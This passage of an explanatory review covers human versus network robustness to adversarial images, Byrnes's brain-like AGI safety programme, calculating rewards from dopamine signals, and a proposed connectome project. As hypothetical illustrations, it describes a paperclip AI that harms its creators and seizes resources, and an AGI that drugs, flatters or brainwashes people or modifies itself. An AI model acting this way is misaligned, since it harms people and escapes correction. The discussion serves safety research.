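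Adversarial examples can fool people under some conditions. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Elsayed's group, in which examples made on ordinary networks misled people only when they had very little time to look. In 2023, Gaziv's group found that small changes to detailed photographs could fool people more easily if the attacked network had first been made robust. *L-WISE* (2024) uses the same technique to make pictures clearer examples of their categories, which helps people learn to tell the categories apart. The changes occasionally add something that wasn't there, such as the outline of a second antelope in the foreground of one picture.

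Bartoldson's group looked for the same effect in the standard CIFAR-10 test. Their record network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked pictures. Three members of the team then labelled these pictures, first with the attack's changes and later without them. They were about 25% less accurate on the altered versions, so the pictures' tiny size does not fully explain their errors. If people labelled all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling that the scaling curves predicted for networks.

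With GPT-4 as a fourth viewer, the group classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fits. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. A network should not be expected to give the original label in such cases, so a perfect score on this benchmark would not indicate human-like vision.

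Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The human figure is partly circular, because the group counted a picture as valid if enough viewers had labelled it correctly. Three colleagues are also a very small sample. But the gap between people and the network is about 17 percentage points with or without the invalid pictures, so human vision still has an advantage worth explaining.

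The size of people's advantage is uncertain because, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, the attack was designed to fool the network, not the viewers. A fair comparison would use image changes designed for each viewer's own visual system. The closest available method is to design them on a robust network that resembles human vision, and Gaziv's results suggest that people would then score below 90%.

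## Reverse-engineering reward and social circuits for specification

A system that sees as robustly as a person could still pursue the wrong objective. In reinforcement learning, designers give a system its objective through a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Designers often get the reward wrong. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including the people who built it, into paperclips. Mammals also learn from rewards, yet they raise their young and often cooperate. Some researchers therefore want to find out what the brain rewards and use this when designing rewards for AI.

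Mineault and colleagues name three drives that could have changed the outcome of the paperclip thought experiment. An AI with social drives would want to avoid causing suffering, and one with a drive to explore safely would avoid large, irreversible changes. A homeostatic drive weakens as it is satisfied, as thirst does, so each further paperclip would bring less reward. Satiation gives only partial protection, because an AI that wants just a thousand paperclips might still seize a steelworks to make sure it never runs short.

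### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, develops a detailed version of this idea in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts he revised in January 2026. The series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do whatever human minds can do, and specifically AGI that learns the way brains do.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain, according to the series' third post, *Two subsystems*. It learns from scratch during a lifetime, like an artificial network that starts with random weights. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by the genes. These circuits supply the innate drives. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives the examples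 that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, and says there are dozens more. Together the drives act as the brain's reward function, which determines how rewarding each situation is.

Byrnes claims that every human desire, even for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem, and *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* summarises his reasons. Reinforcement learning doesn't create goals by itself, so MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others for parenting and social behaviour. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that facts alone never imply what ought to be. By this principle, a cortex that only learned to predict its sensory input would acquire facts but no goals.

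The MuZero argument shows that a learner needs some source of reward, but evolution could have put part of that source in the cortex. The rodent findings are more specific, though parenting in mice is very different from a human sense of justice.

The most disputed premise is that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, to reject it, because they believe in innate cognitive modules. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has pretrained. If either group is right, a map of the steering subsystem could miss some of what people innately want.

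Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis", and its author has proposed since 2016 that evolution built many specific loss functions to train different parts of the cortex. Mineault's group notes that most of the genetic variety among brain cell types lies below the cortex. We would expect this if evolution had built many special-purpose circuits there, but the variety doesn't show what any of them rewards.

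### How a learned idea could trigger an innate drive

Suppose someone feels a rush of pleasure when Jun tells them that Xiu finds them cute. The pleasure presumably depends on an innate drive, but the genes contain nothing about Xiu. The person's cortex learned who Xiu is and what "cute" means, and stores this knowledge as patterns with no labels that an innate circuit could read. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. The latest version of his paper *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches a possible solution.

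His simplest example is fear of spiders. The brainstem contains a crude detector for small skittering shapes, which makes the person tense and draws their attention to the spider. A predictor in the amygdala or a nearby area learns which patterns in the cortex accompany the tension, and later the word "spider" alone can cause it. The predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see, because otherwise someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared might come to fear her.

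Byrnes thinks that social instincts start in a similar way:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that means "thinking of a conspecific", a member of the same species. Predictors learn to switch it on for people who aren't present.
2. The signal briefly stops the cortex from attending to the person's own bodily sensations. For a fraction of a second, the cortex can represent what the other person feels instead.
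3. The steering subsystem reads out this feeling. If the other person is a friend, their pleasure is rewarding. If they are an enemy, their suffering is.

The same circuit could make people want to be liked. Ann's circuit responds strongly at moments such as eye contact with Ben, when he is often thinking about her. If Ben feels pleasure at that moment, it is often about Ann, so she finds it rewarding to be liked.

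Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the innate detectors, but *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the conspecific signal is in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus. Researchers could look for it by finding an innate face detector, tracing where its output goes and testing each destination.

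### Editing the drives before copying them

The series' twelfth post, *Two paths forward*, sets out the plan, which is to find the circuits behind human social instincts, edit them and install the result in an AGI. Researchers would not need to specify the AGI's goals in detail. They would base their confidence in it on knowing the drives that produced those goals.

Byrnes answers the objection that humans are not safe with the editing step, in which designers would leave out drives such as schadenfreude, rage and lust for power. Mineault's group also favours selective copying. It argues that copying even an admirable person such as Gandhi would be risky, because a copy with slightly different physical details or experiences might behave differently, as identical twins can. The group adds that AI may need different values from people, because two species that compete for the same niche tend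 to come into conflict.

Selective copying works only if designers can separate good drives from bad ones. Byrnes believes compassion can be separated from schadenfreude. In his model, designers could fix the setting that marks someone as friend or enemy so that the AGI treats everyone as a friend. But the circuit works by briefly simulating other people's feelings, and an AGI that never feels spite might fail to recognise it in others. He suspects that some other pairs of good and bad drives can't be separated.

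Good drives can also have bad results. Byrnes thinks that an AGI driven only by sympathy might put everyone on a heroin drip, because that would maximise their pleasure. A desire for approval could restrain it, but if that desire were too strong, the AGI might flatter or even brainwash people. He argues that sympathy of some intermediate strength should influence the AGI without overriding everything else, but he doesn't know what that strength is.

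A copied drive may also act differently in another learner. Human instincts develop in a human body, among people with roughly comparable power, and an AGI's circumstances would be very different. The copy would probably be incomplete too. Byrnes suggests we can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

Designers can't predict an AGI's behaviour just by looking at people, because it won't resemble humans in every respect. They need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which Byrnes describes as a textbook that nobody has written. The problem resembles distribution shift, except that the learner changes as well as its inputs.

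Raising the AGI in a loving family would not be enough. People have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, which lack human instincts, and it has sometimes ended in serious injuries. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left the family, in a world its designers don't control. Byrnes still thinks its early experience could matter, because an AGI might make irreversible decisions, or modify itself, before later experience corrected its early goals.

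He regards the problem as unsolved. Nobody knows what reward function would keep a brain-like AGI from being indifferent to human welfare, and he wants reward function design to become its own research field. Even a good design might not last, because competition could favour developers who replaced generous AGIs with selfish ones.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to language models. Byrnes argues that their abilities come mostly from imitating people, so their willingness to follow instructions is little evidence of how a brain-like AGI would behave. By the same reasoning, drives designed for a brain-like learner might not work in a language model. But developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, which requires good rewards too.

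### Inferring objectives from brain data and behaviour

Byrnes has worked mainly from theory and published experiments. Mineault's group assesses three ways to infer the brain's objectives from data: comparing the brain with networks trained on different losses, working backwards from behaviour, and calculating rewards from dopamine signals.

The comparison with networks relies on the methods used for representations. Researchers train several networks with different losses and see whose activity best matches the brain's. A good match often fails to identify the loss. Networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted brain activity equally well in people listening to English podcasts, although the listeners spoke only English. When the group examined Brain-Score's visual benchmarks in 2024, scores had hardly risen in six years.

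The group suggests using stimuli for which the candidate networks predict different responses, and testing a much wider range of losses. This might reveal how sensory and language areas learn, but it would reveal less about what an animal wants, because learning to represent food well is different from wanting to eat.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which an animal's observed behaviour would be a good strategy. Many reward functions usually fit. For example, any behaviour would be optimal if every outcome were equally rewarding. The answer also depends on how rational researchers assume the animal is. A rat that turns left may prefer the food on the left, or it may have forgotten about the food on the right. Mineault and colleagues add that current methods handle only small sets of possible situations.

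### Calculating a reward from a dopamine signal

Many dopamine neurons deep in the brain fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. According to the standard theory, they signal a reward prediction error. Let V(s) be the value of a situation s, meaning the total reward the animal expects from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the animal receives a reward r as it moves from s to s′, the prediction error is

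δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Researchers who measured δ and knew the values could solve for the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′).

Suppose δ = 0.5, V(s) = 2, V(s′) = 3 and γ = 0.9. Then

r = 0.5 + 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.2.

Dopamine could rise even when the immediate reward is slightly negative, for example when an animal is wading through cold water and the far bank looks more promising than it had expected. A burst of dopamine therefore doesn't mean that the animal enjoyed the moment.

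Researchers have to estimate V, and the estimate will contain errors. Some of these are harmless. Suppose the estimate for each situation s is wrong by a fixed amount e(s). The calculated reward becomes

r + e(s) − γe(s′).

If the animal passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the errors add up, after discounting, to

[e(s₀) − γe(s₁)] + γ[e(s₁) − γe(s₂)] + γ²[e(s₂) − γe(s₃)] + … = e(s₀).

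Everything cancels except the error for the starting point, which is the same whatever the animal does next. The errors therefore change the total reward of every course of action equally, so the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for additions to the reward that cancel in this way, which are called shaping terms.

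In the example, if the estimate of V(s) is 3 instead of 2, the calculated reward is 0.8 instead of −0.2. But the calculated reward for the previous step, which led into s, is then too low by 0.9. Since a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much, the two errors cancel. (In a task that ends, the estimate also has to be right at the end, because no later step can cancel an error there.)

Other mistakes don't cancel out. If researchers assumed that γ was 0.8 instead of 0.9, for example, they would calculate a reward of 0.1 and mistake a mild punishment for a mild reward.

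The recordings also cover only what the animal does. Once it has learned a routine, its prediction errors along that routine average about zero. Researchers need recordings of the animal trying alternatives to find out how rewarding they are. An AI trained on the calculated rewards might meet situations that no recorded animal experienced, where the reward function could be badly wrong.

### Why real dopamine signals are less tidy

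The formula assumes one fixed reward and one error signal, but animals have separate drives for food, water, sleep and company, and their dopamine neurons respond to different things. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal and may be unpleasant to one that has drunk enough, so s has to include the animal's thirst as well as its surroundings. Drives also change with age and social context.

Alexander and Gershman (2021), in *Representation learning with reward prediction errors*, note that dopamine also affects the perception of time, that bursts of it precede movements, and that it reaches areas such as the hippocampus, whose functions are not specific to reward. Their simulations suggest that prediction errors also help the brain learn how to represent situations. If so, the way an animal divides the world into situations may change as it learns. The errors in researchers' estimates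 of V would then change too, but the cancellation requires them to stay fixed.

The units of reward are another complication. *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference* (2026) cites evidence that dopamine errors reflect how useful a reward is to the animal instead of its physical amount, so twice as much juice need not be twice as rewarding. This helps the proposal, because researchers want to know what the animal values. But the paper also predicts that the reward behind the signal depends on the animal's current policy, so a reward function calculated under one policy might be wrong for an AI that follows another.

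Mineault's group suggests combining dopamine recordings with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. The recordings can then rule out reward functions that fit the behaviour, and vice versa. Earlier studies mostly inferred rewards from behaviour alone, then compared them with brain activity. They also tended to use simple gambling tasks, which involve few of the drives that matter for specification.

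### How songbirds learn what to reward

The best-understood learned reward in the brain comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises until its own song matches. While it sings, brain areas that hold the memory compare each fragment with the tutor's version, with millisecond precision. Dopamine neurons fire more when a fragment sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. These signals train the circuits that control singing.

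The reward is internal, since the bird judges its own song. It is also partly learned, because the bird has an innate drive to match a tutor but has to learn the song from that tutor. This fits Byrnes's claim that desires come directly or indirectly from innate drives, but it means that a map of the innate circuits wouldn't show which song a particular bird is trying to sing.

Mineault and colleagues speculate that people learn to value abstract things in a similar way, such as the aesthetic standards of a mentor. The cortex would learn to recognise these standards and send its evaluation to the older reward circuits. An AI with such a mechanism could learn from people what to value, so its designers wouldn't have to list every value in advance. But it could also learn from bad examples. Matching a song is also an unusually clear objective, because the bird can compare two sounds. It is much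 harder to say what an AI trying to be fair would compare its actions with.

### A plan to map five brains

In 2025, Marblestone and Payne proposed mapping the reward circuits directly. Existing mammalian connectomes covered only small pieces of cortex and left out the deeper structures that drive bonding, parenting and play. The proposed Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative would map five whole brains in five years for $150 million, with $50 million for equipment and $100 million for running costs. The US Congress would fund it through the National Science Foundation.

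The five brains come from four species with contrasting social lives:

- The laboratory mouse, one male and one female.
- The prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs.
- The tree shrew, which is highly territorial and more closely related to primates.
- The naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies.

A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. To map it with older methods, researchers would have to cut it into extremely thin slices, image them with electron microscopes and spend hundreds of person-years correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons. The proposal relies mainly on light microscopes instead. A chemical treatment expands the tissue to make fine details visible, protein "barcodes" help tell neurons apart, and software traces them. Marblestone and Payne estimate that these methods could soon cut the cost of a mouse connectome from about a billion dollars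 to $30 million.

Under the plan's ambitious timetable, the team would release a pilot map of about ten cubic millimetres, or 2% of a mouse brain, in the first year. By the end of the second, it would deliver a complete male mouse connectome with the main cell types and neurotransmitters labelled. It would label the reward circuits in the third year and add the other three species in the fourth, when alignment researchers would also be invited to search the maps for steering circuits. Both proposers have a stake in the plan, since Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops this kind of mapping, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which pioneered the type of organisation that would carry it out.

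Wiring alone may not reveal what a circuit rewards, since Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that identically wired networks can work differently. The hypothalamus is probably especially hard, because many of its neurons also release hormones and other chemicals that act far from any synapse. Labelling the cell types would help, but researchers would still need to record from the circuits and stimulate them in living animals.

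Marblestone and Payne argue that comparing species will show which circuits mammals share and which ones vary with social behaviour. That should keep researchers from overgeneralising from one animal. But the plan includes only one vole, one tree shrew and one mole-rat, so a difference between two maps could reflect the individuals rather than the species. Voles and mice also differ in many ways besides monogamy. The maps are therefore more likely to help researchers choose which circuits to test than to identify the source of pair bonding by themselves.

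### Speed and side effects

Even with immediate funding, the five maps would not have been complete until about 2030, and the experiments to interpret them would take longer. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come sooner or later. If it comes near the early end of that range, the maps would be too late to guide its design.

Mineault accepts that neuroscience is slow, but hopes AI agents will speed it up. Some projects depend on one researcher's work for a decade. By mid-2026, an AI agent had matched or beaten the best existing methods for predicting neural activity, and he expects such agents to become more independent.

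AI agents would speed up the analysis of a connectome more than its collection. They can check a proof or a program easily, but a claim about what an animal finds rewarding eventually has to be tested on an animal. Mineault acknowledges that such experiments are expensive and that the agents will need specialised tools that no single lab can build. The theoretical side of Byrnes's programme has fewer of these delays, since a researcher can propose a reward function and try it in simulated agents straight away. A simulation could expose a bad design but couldn't show that human brains work the same way.

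The findings could also make AI more capable. Byrnes's programme partly avoids this by separating what the brain finds rewarding from how it learns. He says neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards and almost none on what its reward function is. A developer who had a description of the compassion circuit would still not know how the cortex learns. Describing the circuits behind curiosity might be more useful for building capable systems, because curiosity makes a learner explore.

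The connectome proposal separates the two much less. Its maps would include the whole cortex, and Marblestone and Payne also promote them as a template for energy-efficient computer chips and a way to secure American leadership in AI. Those benefits could help win funding from Congress, but developers would get them even if nobody found a social circuit worth copying.
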